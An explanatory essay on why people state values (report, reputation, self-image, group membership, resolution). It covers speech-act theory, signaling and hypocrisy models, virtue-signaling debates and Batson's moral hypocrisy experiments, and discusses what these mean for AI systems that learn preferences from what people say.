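# Expressive, Aspirational and Signaling Functions of Value Statements

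## What a statement of value can do besides describe

A value statement is any utterance, survey answer, vote or published text in which a speaker indicates what they consider good, right or important. The most obvious reading, the descriptive one, treats it as a true or false report of what the speaker values. People also make value statements to improve their reputation, protect their self-image, show loyalty to a group, or say who they want to become. Psychologists, economists, political scientists and philosophers have studied these functions with quite different methods. The results matter to people who build AI systems, because these systems learn what people want partly from what people say.

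A woman who flies abroad on holiday six times a year might say "I care about the environment". Many people resemble her. In *‘Green’ on the ground but not in the air*, Alcock, White and colleagues (2017) analyzed two surveys, one of 3,923 people in England and one of 14,419 across the United Kingdom. After adjusting for income, education and other differences, they found no sign that people with greener attitudes were less likely to fly for leisure, or flew less far when they did. The same attitudes did go with greener habits at home, such as avoiding products with excess packaging. Both the attitudes and the behavior were self-reported. The gap matters because flying can emit a lot of carbon dioxide. Alcock and colleagues cite a figure of about two tonnes per passenger for a return trip from Europe to Thailand, around half the yearly world average per person.

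### Five jobs for one sentence

Her sentence may be a plain report that she cares about the natural world. Her flights are then only weak evidence against it, since a person can care about one thing and care more about another.

A statement of value may be an attempt to gain a reputation. For example, a woman whose dinner guests admire green opinions may voice her own so that they will admire hers too. Virtue signaling usually means making moral statements so that others will think the speaker morally good. More generally, a signal is an act that changes what others believe about the actor. It informs them only if people who lack the trait being signaled find the act harder or less worthwhile, a condition that signaling models make precise.

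A person who states a value may also be her own audience. Self-signaling means acting or speaking to keep or improve one's opinion of oneself. For the study *Flying in the face of environmental concern*, researchers interviewed self-described green consumers who still flew, and interpreted their answers using the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. Some interviewees had not changed how they traveled and offered justifications instead, a few of them tied to personal identity. But an interviewer is also an audience, so we cannot tell from such answers whether people were reassuring themselves or seeking someone else's good opinion.

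A statement of value can also signal membership in a group, as when someone says they care about the environment to show that they belong among people who do. This makes collected value statements hard to interpret. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points to slogans such as "Abolish the Police" and "Family Values", which people give when asked for their values. Such a slogan may show only which group the person belongs to, or it may be shorthand for a worked-out position on community safety or child welfare. A system that stores only the text cannot distinguish between the two.

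Finally, she may be making a resolution. An aspirational statement names values that a person wants to have or live by but does not yet fully. If she says "I care about the environment" as a resolution, perhaps after a week of news about wildfires, she means something close to "I am going to be someone who cares about the environment."

The expressive function of a statement is what making it does for the speaker, apart from any outcome it brings about. This covers some of the items on this list, including the comfort of reassuring herself and the satisfaction of siding with her own people. It doesn't cover reputation, which depends on what the other guests come to believe. A single statement can serve all five purposes over one dinner.

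### Direction of fit

Philosophers of language distinguish the content of an utterance from its force, which is how the speaker means it to be taken. "You'll be more punctual in the future", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, can be a prediction, a command or a threat. Grammatical form doesn't determine force either, so the flyer can utter her sentence as a resolution even though it has the form of a report.

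The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list his wife has given him while a detective follows and writes down whatever he buys. The two lists may match word for word. But if both lists include butter and the man has bought margarine, the detective should correct his list, while the husband's list needs no correction because his mistake is in what he bought. John Searle later based a classification of speech acts on this contrast. Assertions have a word-to-world direction of fit, meaning that the words should match how things are. Commands and promises have a world-to-word direction of fit, meaning that the world should come to match the words.

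A resolution is like a promise in that breaking it does not make it false. Suppose the flyer books a trip to Lisbon on Monday. If her statement was a report, the booking is a reason to doubt it. If it was a resolution, she has failed to keep it, but it remains the standard for judging what she did. Her sincerity is still open to question, since people can make promises they don't intend to keep, and a tenth flight after a tenth resolution is fair evidence that she never intended to stop.

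The other three jobs fit this scheme less well. A badge resembles a cheer, and "Hooray for Arsenal!" appears to have no direction of fit. Reputation and reassurance are effects of speaking, which J. L. Austin, who started the modern study of speech acts, distinguished from the act itself. His test is whether a speaker can do something by saying that she does it. Saying "I urge you to leave" is an act of urging, but nobody persuades anyone by saying "I persuade you." Likewise, the flyer can resolve to fly less by saying "I resolve to fly less", but she cannot gain her friends' admiration by saying that she hereby gains it.

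A speaker who admitted that she was stating a value to improve her reputation would often spoil the attempt. H. P. Grice held that a speaker means something only when she intends the audience to recognize her intention. In his example, a man leaves Smith's handkerchief at a crime scene so that the police will suspect Smith. The man has not told the police anything, because he does not intend them to recognize what he is doing. A bid for reputation often works the same way, so asking a speaker what she meant is a poor way to find out whether she was making one.

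### Two claims that share a word

"Expressive" can be confused with expressivism, a family of theories in metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims are. Charles Stevenson, an early expressivist, held that moral words mainly express feelings and stir similar feelings in others, though he allowed that they also have some descriptive meaning. Allan Gibbard proposed, roughly, that calling an act rational expresses acceptance of a set of rules that permits it, and he analyzed moral judgments in terms of judgments about what is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* illustrates the common idea with two ways of expressing dislike. A person can say "I dislike this" or boo, and on some of these theories, saying "Lying is wrong" works much like booing.

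Expressivism is a claim about what moral language means, so it would apply even to a sentence in a diary that nobody reads. The claim about social function concerns what people achieve by using moral language, and neither claim supports the other. A philosopher who thinks moral sentences state facts can agree that people often say them to win approval, and an expressivist can believe that most moral talk is uncalculated. Stevenson comes closest to combining the two claims, because he thinks moral words serve to stir others, which is an effect on an audience. But he treats this effect as part of the words' conventional role, whatever a particular speaker gains by using them.

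Expressivism is mainly about sentences like "Wrecking the climate is wrong." The flyer's sentence, "I care about the environment," describes the speaker's attitude, so an expressivist can call it true or false like any other remark about someone's psychology. The speaker can still use it to signal group membership.

### Sincerity is a separate matter

A statement can be sincere even if it improves the speaker's reputation, though people who notice the benefit tend to conclude that she did not mean it. A speech act is sincere when the speaker has the state of mind it expresses, which is belief for an assertion and intention for a promise. Her reputation depends on what other people think, so she can believe every word and also be admired for saying it. She may even have spoken because she wanted admiration, and she could still have believed what she said.

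The reverse case, a statement that is insincere but accurate, is stranger but possible. Suppose she thinks of herself as a fraud and says the sentence only to please her hosts. Yet for years she has mended her clothes and avoided packaging with nobody watching, and news of an oil spill ruins her day. Most people would say that she cares, which would make her statement accurate even though she thought it was a lie. Such mixtures are plausible given the surveys that Alcock and colleagues analyzed, in which green attitudes were associated with greener behavior at home but not with flying less.

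An experiment in which people express greener values when others are present shows that an audience affects what they say. Concluding that they don't believe what they say requires a further premise. A resolution expresses an intention, and someone who resolves to fly less can fully intend to do so while knowing exactly how many flights she took last year.

### Why a machine needs an assumption about speech

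Human listeners use tact and their knowledge of the speaker to interpret a statement of value. A machine that learns what people want needs an explicit way to do this, or its designers will build in an assumption without noticing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that this has happened with revealed preference, the economists' idea that behavior shows what people value, which AI researchers have largely adopted without considering alternatives. Yet according to *The Specification Trap* (2025), a single recorded choice may reflect a deep ethical commitment, a whim, social conformity, a misunderstanding, or an attempt to steer what the AI does later.

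Speech enters the usual models as one more choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave the general recipe. A person picks an option c from a set of options, which for language means the things she could have said. A "grounding function" ψ maps each option to robot behavior that would fit the words. The model then assumes

P(c | r) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c))),

where r is the reward function, a numerical score for how good each course of behavior is by her lights, and β measures how reliably she chooses well. In plain words, she tends to say whatever she would most like to see carried out. That is sensible for their example, "Do not go over the water", spoken to a robot. It is a stronger assumption at a dinner party.

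In an example with invented numbers, the machine has two hypotheses about the flyer. Either she wants people to spare the environment, so the fulfillment of her sentence is worth 1 to her and the opposite 0, or she is indifferent and both are worth 0. With β = 2 and two things she might say, the caring flyer says "I care" with probability 0.88 and the indifferent one with probability 0.5. A machine that starts at even odds and hears the sentence moves to 64 percent for caring. If the guests admire the sentence so much that indifferent people also say it 88 percent of the time, hearing it should leave the odds unchanged. But the formula has no term for the guests, so the machine still moves to 64 percent. A designer who adds such a term must decide how much of what people say to attribute to admiration. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note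 that researchers have extended this noisy-choice model to stated preferences and utterances, and object that it treats people's systematic errors as random.

### Three flyers with one behavior

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of data about a person's behavior can, on its own, settle what she values. The paper describes a person as a pair (p, R). Her reward function R scores every action in every situation between −1 and 1. The planner p turns that reward into conduct and contains all her rationality, weakness and bias. An observer sees only the policy π, the complete list of what she does in each situation, and a pair is compatible with her behavior when p(R) = π.

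Speaking is an action, so the flyer's policy includes what she says at dinner as well as her bookings. Each of the three pairs below, again with invented scores, leads her to buy the ticket and say that she cares.

| Flyer | Score for buying / staying home | Score for saying it / keeping quiet | Planner | What a helper that served R would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed: values the environment above travel | 0.5 / 0.8 | 0.1 / 0 | Gives in when a cheap fare is on the screen; otherwise takes the higher score | Help her not to book |
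| For show: does not value the environment | 0.5 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 | Takes the higher score | Book, and help her look green |
| Consistent: values the environment, but less than travel | 0.6 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 0 | Takes the higher score | Book, and spare the environment where that costs her no trip |

The first flyer's mistake is in taking the flight, just as the husband's mistake in Anscombe's example is in buying margarine when his shopping list says butter. The second flyer has misled her friends and got what she wanted. The third has made no mistake, either in speaking or in flying.

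More observation can distinguish the two accounts only if the observer holds fixed the planner, which turns her reward function into behavior. Suppose she is privately offered a train that is as quick and cheap as the plane. The consistent flyer takes it, while the flyer for show has no reason to. But if she takes the train, a defender of the second account can still say that she was keeping up the act for her own benefit, or that the habit has stuck. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even perfect knowledge of her whole policy π, including what she does in private, is compatible with every reward function R, because the planner p could ignore R and output π regardless. They add, from earlier work, that whatever an AI then does on her behalf, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function.

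Most of their paper shows why the natural repair, preferring simple explanations, fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. By this measure, three absurd pairs are among the simplest available. In the first, the person wants nothing and merely behaves. In the second, she wants exactly each thing she does, at the moment she does it. In the third, she wants the opposite of everything she does and chooses the worst option every time. Each needs only the policy and a few more lines of code. Any sensible pair (p, R) also has a counterpart (−p, −R) of about the same length, so the weak-willed flyer who values the environment can be described about as simply as someone who hates it and whose planning is reversed. These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which such operations are short to write. They argue only informally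 that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones, and they label this claim a conjecture.

Armstrong and Mindermann agree that nobody takes the backwards planner seriously, and they base their answer on this. People constantly judge one another's wants and weaknesses and often agree, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observation. A normative assumption is one that observed behavior cannot supply and that settles which of a person's acts and words count as showing her values. Ruling out the backwards planner is one such assumption. Others are that people mean what they say about their values, or that a person's bookings show her values and her statements do not.

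The choice among them has measurable consequences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that her regrets shrink over time, the observer may be unable to recover her full preferences. If the observer assumes the noisy-choice model given above, the paper derives bounds on the error, but those bounds depend on how accurate the model is. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that no realistic model of how people's preferences lead to their actions will be free of error. They cite experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward and a less wrong one led to smaller errors. An assumption about speech can therefore be worth improving even if it remains imperfect.

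*Normative assumptions*, an online essay that uses the same (p, R) pairs, considers possible assumptions, including that stated regret is accurate. If the flyer groans at the gate that she should never have booked, this assumption favors the weak-willed reading, unless the groan is also for show. Asking her about that would only produce another statement. A better example in the essay is that people offer more for a product after hearing a high random number, which everyone calls a bias. They might also offer more after a compliment from the seller, which is harder to classify. If they offer more because the exchange will be broadcast to the world, the essay counts this as perfectly rational, since people do care about their public standing. By that reasoning, the flyer who speaks for show also reveals a value, though not the one she named, and a machine that discarded her statement as noise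 would miss it.

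## Models and arguments about value talk as a signal

When a statement also wins the speaker admiration, how far a listener should believe it depends on who else would have made it. Suppose an environmental group welcomes newcomers it believes to be committed, and being welcomed is worth 3 points to anyone. Newcomers can prove their commitment by giving up flying for a year. This is a loss of 1 point for a committed newcomer, who would mostly rather not fly anyway, and 5 points for an uncommitted one. A committed newcomer therefore gains 2 points overall by giving up flying, while an uncommitted one would lose 2, so only committed newcomers do it and the group can treat a year without flying as proof of commitment.

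More generally, if B is the benefit of acceptance, an act separates the two kinds of people when

cost to the committed < B < cost to the uncommitted.

A large sacrifice does not by itself show commitment. If an act cost everyone 2, everyone would perform it, and if it cost everyone 4, nobody would, so the group could not use either act to tell who was committed. A signal can also stop working when the benefit rises. If the group became fashionable and the value of its welcome rose to 6, uncommitted people would give up flying too.

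Game theorists call a message cheap talk when sending it doesn't directly change the sender's payoff. Both newcomers can say "I care about the environment" without losing anything, and each could gain 3, so both say it and the group learns nothing about which of them is committed. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker, unlike the uncommitted newcomer, has no reason to mislead the listener, as when someone tells a robot not to go over the water.

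### What exposure adds

A declaration can still be informative if the group punishes people whose conduct contradicts it. Suppose the group would shame anyone it caught flying after such a declaration, and being shamed would mean a loss of 10. An uncommitted newcomer who means to go on flying would gain 3 by speaking but risk losing 10. If the chance of exposure is 0.2, his expected loss is 2 and he speaks. If the chance is 0.4, his expected loss is 4 and he keeps quiet. His choice changes at 0.3, where the expected loss equals the gain. (If exposure also loses him the group's welcome, it changes at about 0.23.) The committed newcomer won't be flying, so she risks almost nothing by making the same declaration.

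A severe penalty for hypocrisy can make up for rare detection. If a speaker weighs each penalty by its probability, a penalty of 40 imposed one time in ten deters him as much as a penalty of 10 imposed four times in ten. The chance of exposure also depends on what he claims. One photograph from a departure lounge exposes a man who claims never to fly, but it is hard to think of one that would expose a man who claims to care about the environment, because he can always answer that he cares about other things too. Vague statements of value are therefore weak signals even in a group that punishes hypocrites severely.

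### Why people punish hypocrites

The penalty needs an explanation of its own, because people condemn hypocrites even when the hypocrisy has harmed nobody. Jeffers and Schaefer (2025), in *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms*, start from two oddities in how people judge it. Ordinary moral judgments add up. If w is what someone says and a is what she does, the overall verdict is

M(w, a) = m_w(w) + m_a(a),

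so a shoplifter who speaks up for human rights comes out ahead of one who doesn't. Hypocrisy breaks this rule. Someone who thinks veganism admirable and meat acceptable will still object to a person who preaches veganism and eats meat, and the good words make the verdict worse. The other oddity is that critics need not mind either the words or the conduct. Al Gore's critics, who set his environmental campaigning against his luxurious lifestyle, came largely from the political right, where people normally see nothing wrong with large homes or private jets.

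Both oddities make sense if the point of the norm is to keep moral talk informative. If good words offset bad conduct, everyone would have a reason to say them. If only people who disapproved of eating meat punished false vegans, false vegans would have less to fear. Jeffers and Schaefer model a vegan organization that is filling a comfortable job. Any applicant gains 1 from getting it. The employer gains 1 by hiring a real vegan, nothing by hiring an omnivore, and something in between by leaving the post empty. With no penalty for lying, omnivores claim to be vegans whenever the claim could get them hired, and the employer can only go by how common vegans are. An expected penalty below 1 doesn't change this. If the expected penalty is above 1, applicants tell the truth in the only equilibrium. The environmental group's numbers fit the same rule when divided by the benefit of 3. An expected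 penalty of 2 becomes 0.67, which is too little, and an expected penalty of 4 becomes 1.33, which is enough.

Real groups will rarely sort people so cleanly, because some people mind disgrace much more than others. The same penalty deters some pretenders but not others, which Jeffers and Schaefer regard as the realistic case. Raising the penalty until nobody pretends would be wasteful, since blaming and punishing are a burden on those who do it.

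Jeffers and Schaefer present this as a conjecture for others to test, and a norm can be useful even if its usefulness doesn't explain why people have it. People often accuse their opponents of hypocrisy, which is hard for the theory to explain because they have more need to know whether they can trust their friends. Jeffers and Schaefer reply that politicians have hijacked the norm, and that even if the pattern holds in private life, groups may have other ways of keeping their own members honest. Together, these replies would fit almost any pattern of accusation, which makes the theory harder to test.

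The norm also creates a risk for people who make aspirational statements. A woman who sincerely resolves to fly less, but expects to lapse, faces the same shame as the man who never meant it. If her chance of being caught is 0.4, she has the same reason as he does to keep quiet. She could instead say, "I want to fly less, and I still fly." Jeffers and Schaefer argue that such a speaker sends no false signal and so escapes the penalty. They cite experiments by Jillian Jordan and colleagues in which people judged honest hypocrites no more harshly than wrongdoers who had professed no principle.

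### Image as one motive among several

So far people have been either committed or not, and have spoken only for gain. Most people who do good deeds have several motives at once. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, give a model in which a person chooses how much of a good deed to do, a, so as to maximize

(v_a + v_y·y)·a − C(a) + x·[γ_a·E(v_a | a, y) − γ_y·E(v_y | a, y)].

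Say the deed is volunteering to plant trees. The first part is what she gets out of it directly. Here v_a is how much she values the work for its own sake, y is the pay per hour, if any, and v_y is how much she cares about money. C(a) is the time and effort the work takes. The terms in square brackets concern her image. E(v_a | a, y) is other people's best estimate of v_a, given how much she volunteered and what the pay was, and γ_a is how much she wants that estimate to be high. E(v_y | a, y) is their estimate of how much she cares about money, and γ_y is how much she minds looking greedy. The visibility of the deed, x, combines the chance that anyone notices, the number of people who hear about it and how long they remember.

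In this model, the desire for a good reputation does not by itself hide people's motives. If nobody is paid and everyone cares equally about their reputation, they all plant more trees by the same amount. Observers who know this can subtract the increase, just as adding five points to every exam score leaves the ranking unchanged. This holds for the version that Bénabou and Tirole solve in detail, with bell-shaped distributions and observers who understand the game. But when some people care much more about their image than others, observers can't tell a devoted planter from a vain one.

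Their equations show how much information survives. Let ρ be the share of someone's above-average effort that observers credit to above-average concern. With no pay, and with the cost parameter and the spread of both concern and vanity set to 1, the equations reduce to

ρ + x²·ρ³ = 1.

When visibility (x) is close to zero, ρ is close to 1, and observers attribute nearly all of the extra effort to real concern. They attribute half of it to real concern at x = 2 and a fifth at x = 10. The share keeps falling as visibility rises but never reaches zero. Publicity also has diminishing returns, because the pull of reputation depends on x times ρ. Going from x = 2 to x = 10 multiplies visibility by five but only doubles the pull.

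Pay similarly makes the signal less clear, because observers begin to wonder whether she came for the money. Bénabou and Tirole see this effect in a Swedish experiment in which researchers invited 238 people to become blood donors. Without payment, 52 percent of the women and 28 percent of the men agreed. With a payment of about $7, the women's rate fell to 30 percent, while the men's rose to 37 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. When people could pass the money to a cancer charity, the women's rate went back to 53 percent. The model fits these results if women care more than men about appearing kind, but that assumption was added to explain the figures.

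A good name requires an audience, so a more direct test is to vary whether others can see what people do. *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, by Ariely, Bracha and Meier, reports experiments showing that image is an important reason people do good, and that payment weakens this motive. Switzerland's introduction of postal voting made voting easier but also stopped neighbors from seeing who had voted. According to a study by Patricia Funk that Bénabou and Tirole cite, overall turnout did not rise, and in small communes it fell.

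Almost anyone can state a value, which is easier than planting trees, so in many settings nearly everyone does. The model separates the honor of taking part, which is how much better participants look than the average person, from the stigma of abstaining, which is how much worse abstainers look. Suppose concern for the environment is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the 90 percent who care most say that they care. Their average concern is 0.55, compared with 0.5 for everyone, so the honor is 0.05. The 10 percent who stay silent average 0.05, so the stigma is 0.45. A listener therefore learns much more about a person's concern from silence than from a statement.

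### The speaker as her own audience

Bénabou and Tirole point out that the same formula describes self-signaling. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so they later use their past actions to judge what kind of person they are. In this reading, x reflects the chance that a woman will forget her motives, and E(v_a | a, y) is her own later estimate of how much she cared.

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec modeled self-signaling at the moment of choice, with one part of the self acting and another drawing conclusions. In their theory, a choice has outcome utility from its effects and diagnostic utility from what it reveals about the chooser. *A Response to Prelec* illustrates the difference with an ex-smoker considering a single cigarette. Smoking it has positive outcome utility, since one cigarette is pleasant and does little damage, but negative diagnostic utility, because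 it would be bad news about what sort of person she is.

An anonymous survey of about 1,300 people suggests that self-image affects what people say as well as what they do. Respondents ranked environmental performance near the top of their priorities in a car and social status near the bottom. They gave nearly the reverse ranking when guessing their neighbors' true preferences. Bénabou and Tirole cite this as evidence of concern for self-image, since anonymity left little reason to impress anyone else. Another possible explanation is that respondents described their own preferences accurately but judged their neighbors too harshly.

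Self-signaling with words has a problem that self-signaling with deeds does not. If an indifferent person could just as easily have told herself "I care about the environment", then she should learn nothing about herself from saying it. Saying it can comfort her only if she overlooks how easy it was to say, or if it makes her more likely to act. Westra and Kelly base their account of signaling as an aid to self-control on this second effect.

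### Does virtue signaling spoil moral discussion?

People have long suspected that moral talk attracts those who want to look good. Descartes, quoted in *WTF?! Covid-19, indignation, and the internet*, thought indignation was much more common in people who wish to appear virtuous than in people who are virtuous. The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke developed a theory of moral grandstanding. On their account, a grandstander contributes to public moral discussion largely because she wants others to think her morally respectable, and she would be disappointed to learn that nobody did. Most writers treat grandstanding as another name for virtue signaling, but *Green and Generous* (2026) ties grandstanding to status and uses virtue signaling more broadly to mean showing commitment to shared values.

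Tosi and Warmke argue that grandstanding corrupts discussion. According to Fanciullo and Hill's summary in *What's Wrong With Virtue Signaling?*, grandstanders repeat what others have said, make ever stronger claims to outdo one another, invent moral problems, exaggerate their outrage and treat their own views as too obvious to need defending. When many people do this, listeners become cynical about moral talk, outrage stops drawing attention to real wrongs, and groups become more extreme.

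The theory is weakest in its step from motive to behavior. A person who wants admiration will say whatever her audience admires. That desire will tempt her to sound angrier than her friends if they admire whoever is angriest, but it will make her careful if they admire careful judgment. So the theory needs evidence about what people with this motive do.

*Moral grandstanding in public discourse* (Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues, 2019) reports six surveys that measured two motives for grandstanding, prestige (a wish to be admired for one's moral views) and dominance (a wish to use those views to shame or subdue opponents). Two surveys used American undergraduates (361 and 356 people), and two used samples matched to the US adult population (1,063 and 2,000 people). The fifth surveyed 499 online workers, 296 of whom answered again after a month, and the sixth surveyed 2,519 people, 1,776 of whom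 answered again after a week. People who reported stronger grandstanding motives also had more status-seeking personalities and reported more moral and political conflict in their daily lives.

These results support the idea that such a motive exists and is stronger in some people than in others, but they don't establish that it damages discussion. Quarrelsome people may both seek status and get into arguments, and self-reports are likely to miss some of a motive that people would rather hide. Grubbs and colleagues also deliberately measured motives rather than particular statements, so the surveys cannot show whether grandstanders' moral claims are more extreme or less accurate than other people's.

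### Whether the signals are evidence

The philosopher Neil Levy defends virtue signaling as a source of evidence. He argues that piling on shows how many people hold a moral view and outrage shows how sure they are, so both give a listener some reason to believe it. Confidence and numbers are also evidence on non-moral questions. You are more likely to follow a stranger's directions to the station if he gives them without hesitating. If two friends disagree about their shares of a restaurant bill and three competent people side with one of them, the other should probably give way.

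Fanciullo and Hill reply that the people checking the bill are trying to get it right, work separately, and are as confident as they sound, whereas virtue signalers want approval, take their cue from one another, and may be exaggerating. Independence matters a lot. Suppose each of five people is right about some yes-or-no question 60 percent of the time. If they agree after thinking separately, a listener who began at even odds should become 88 percent confident. If four of them copied the first, she should be only 60 percent confident.

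But a modest person who adopts her friends' opinion because she trusts them duplicates their evidence just as much as someone who copies them for approval. Virtue signalers differ in having an ulterior motive, and on this the two sides are closer than they appear. Levy accepts that the signals are evidence only if they are mostly honest. Fanciullo and Hill accept that a "whole-hearted" signaler, who wants approval and also believes what she says, can provide some evidence. They add that listeners can seldom tell her from a "half-hearted" signaler, who doesn't much care about the cause, or a "cold-hearted" one, who doesn't believe what she says. When all three are common, a sensible listener gives less weight to everyone's moral testimony, including that of people who never wanted approval, which is the same pooling problem as in the vegan employer example.

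Levy also thinks virtue signaling helps people find trustworthy partners, partly because strong emotion is hard to fake. Blushing, for example, is mostly involuntary. This may be true of face-to-face conversation, but it applies poorly to typed outrage, since readers can't see whether the author is blushing. He adds that taking a moral position exposes the speaker to condemnation if she later violates it. That risk also exists online, but it depends on whether anyone can catch her.

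More broadly, Fanciullo and Hill reply to Levy that the benefits he lists come from "norm signaling", their term for expressing commitment to a norm whatever the motive. On their account, virtue signaling is norm signaling plus a desire for recognition, and the desire contributes nothing useful. This is right about any given statement, since wanting recognition doesn't make the statement better evidence. But it leaves open whether the speaker would have said anything without the prospect of recognition.

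### Signals about the audience

That possibility is central to the philosopher Evan Westra's defense of virtue signaling. In *Virtue signaling and moral progress*, Westra (2021) argues that many bad practices survive because people conform to what they think others do and approve of, whatever they privately believe. English gentlemen went on dueling long after they knew the arguments against it. One of them, in a will written the night before he was killed in a duel, asked God's pardon for what he was about to do. Learning that other people now despise such a practice can end it, even where arguments alone may not.

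Westra's main example is flight-shaming, the campaign to make frequent flying embarrassing. A few sincere activists start it, and others join in because condemning flights makes them look good. Everyone else then hears so much condemnation that they revise their idea of what their neighbors approve of, and some fly less. This can work even if the people who joined to look good are insincere. Westra notes that the movement coincided with drops in air travel in several countries. That is suggestive, but the timing alone can't show that shaming caused the drops or that status-seekers did much of the shaming.

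Westra expects two things to keep signalers in check. Audiences enjoy exposing hypocrites, as they did in 2020 when people and companies that declared support for racial justice were sent evidence of their past conduct with the caption "This you?" Anyone who makes wild claims also risks looking foolish. Both checks need a critical audience, and Westra concedes that a partisan one may not challenge dubious claims about the other side. He cites studies suggesting that people who reflect still catch falsehoods that suit their politics, but those studies mostly concern fake news, which can be checked against facts, and exaggerated moral condemnation is harder to catch.

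Fanciullo and Hill object that the mechanism works equally well in the opposite direction. In a group that opposes gun control, speakers win admiration by demanding fewer restrictions than the last speaker did. Westra can accept this, since he calls virtue signaling a vehicle for both good and bad norms. The remaining dispute is whether virtue signaling does more good than harm overall, which Fanciullo and Hill agree is an empirical question.

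Westra's argument has a consequence for anyone trying to learn from value statements, whichever side of the debate is right. A person who speaks for approval says what she thinks her listeners approve of, so her words may be good evidence of their values even if they are poor evidence of her own. But her words can also mislead about her listeners' values. A listener will hear unanimous support for a norm nobody wants if everyone praises it only because they think everyone else believes in it.

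### Offending the right people

In *Vice Signaling*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò (2021) uses that term for behaving badly by the standards of a disliked group to gain standing in one's own. His opening example is a writer who declared, in obscene terms, that he didn't care about Justine Damond, a white woman whom a Minneapolis police officer had shot dead. In Táíwò's reading, the writer was showing solidarity with readers angry at the indifference that greeted Black victims, and the declaration worked because it outraged white readers. Someone who took the statement literally would be misled, because they would hear only indifference to her death and miss the solidarity.

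Vice signaling can also meet the cost condition better than ordinary moral talk. Under white rule in Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, etiquette forbade Black people to wear hats in front of white people. Nationalist leaders wore them in front of white officials, and being willing to do so became a mark of political credibility. This plausibly worked as a signal because a man who still hoped for favors from those officials had more to lose by wearing a hat. Táíwò says such acts build solidarity and make people reconsider the rules being broken.

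Táíwò also warns that a group that rewards its members for enraging outsiders comes to admire whatever offends them, and its own values constrain it less as hostility grows. The group's aims can also shift, as when opponents of mass incarceration, in his imagined example, begin by using social media to close prisons and end by judging their success in retweets. If he is right, a statement that began as a mere signal can change what the speaker values, so a listener who takes it literally later may be less mistaken than one who did so earlier.

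### How much to discount

A reputational motive makes a statement weaker evidence of commitment because it leads more uncommitted people to make it. In the earlier example of the environmental group, suppose uncommitted newcomers differ in how bad they think exposure would be, with their estimates of the penalty spread evenly from 0 to 20. Half of all newcomers are committed, and they always make the statement. An uncommitted newcomer makes it when the chance of exposure times his estimated penalty is less than 3.

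| Chance of exposure | Uncommitted newcomers who speak | Chance that a speaker is committed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 57% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 19% | 84% |

The top row is the only case in which the group learns nothing from the statement, because there all the uncommitted find it worthwhile to speak. The value of the group's welcome also matters. If it were 6, the uncommitted would speak as often at an exposure of 0.4 as they now do at 0.2, and the figure of 73 percent would fall to 57. If it were zero, they would have no reason to speak, and the group could believe everyone who did.

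By the same reasoning, "I care about the environment" is stronger evidence from a woman whose colleagues can see her travel bookings than on a dating profile, where the writer may have more to gain and nobody is likely to check.

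## Laboratory experiments that set moral words against conduct

Caring about the environment and wanting to appear to care usually lead people to say the same things and make the same small sacrifices. To distinguish the two motives, an experimenter needs a situation in which people can appear moral without acting morally. The psychologist Daniel Batson created one in the 1990s to test for moral hypocrisy, which he defined as the motive to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices of being moral.

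### A coin behind a closed door

*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) reports three studies with a total of 80 female undergraduates. Each woman had to divide two tasks between herself and another participant. Maureen Sie's *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (2015) describes one task as easy and rewarded with a raffle ticket for a $30 prize, and the other as dull and unrewarded. The woman chose alone, behind a closed door. She would not meet the other participant, who would not learn that anyone had chosen.

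In Study 1 the researchers did not mention morality. Sixteen of the 20 women took the better task, and only one said afterwards that this was moral. Their conduct differed from their moral judgment, but nobody in this study had tried to appear moral.

In Study 2 the researchers suggested a fair method, flipping a coin. Ten of 20 participants flipped it, and nine of those ten ended up with the better task. A fair coin favors at least nine of ten flippers with probability

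(10 + 1)/1024 = 11/1024,

or about 1 percent. If the coin gave five of the women the dull task, four of those five must have overridden it. That is only the likeliest split, since nobody watched the flips.

In Study 3, participants could accept an assignment from the experimenter, and they were significantly more likely to do so when it gave them the better task. They could favor themselves by accepting only favorable assignments, without having to misreport a coin flip.

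These samples are very small. Ten flippers are enough to make it implausible that a fair coin decided the outcomes, but too few to measure how common cheating is. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of flippers who would end up with the better task runs from about 55 percent to nearly 100, so the share of losers who override the coin could be as low as one in ten.

Batson's group also varied the stakes and the audience. Sie reports that when poor performance on the dull task would bring electric shocks, only 30 percent of participants used the coin and everyone took the better task. When the other participant was going to hear how the decision was made, more people used the coin, but they did not divide the tasks any more evenly.

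### What the flippers told themselves

On a scale from 1 (not morally right) to 9 (morally right), people who took the better task after flipping the coin rated their choice 7.11 on average, while those who took it without flipping rated theirs 3.56. Someone who flips a coin, cheats and still feels moral seems to be deceiving herself. Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered two possibilities in *Moral Hypocrisy*. She might misperceive what she did, for example by never clearly deciding which side of the coin stood for which task. Or she might see what she did but avoid comparing it with her standard of fairness.

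The researchers tested for misperception by labeling the sides of the coin with the two assignments, but the flips still favored the people who flipped. They tested for avoidance with a mirror, since earlier research had found that people cheat less when they can see themselves. The bias in the coin flips disappeared. Sie reports that even among people who didn't use the coin, the share taking the better task fell from about 90 percent without a mirror to 62 percent with one.

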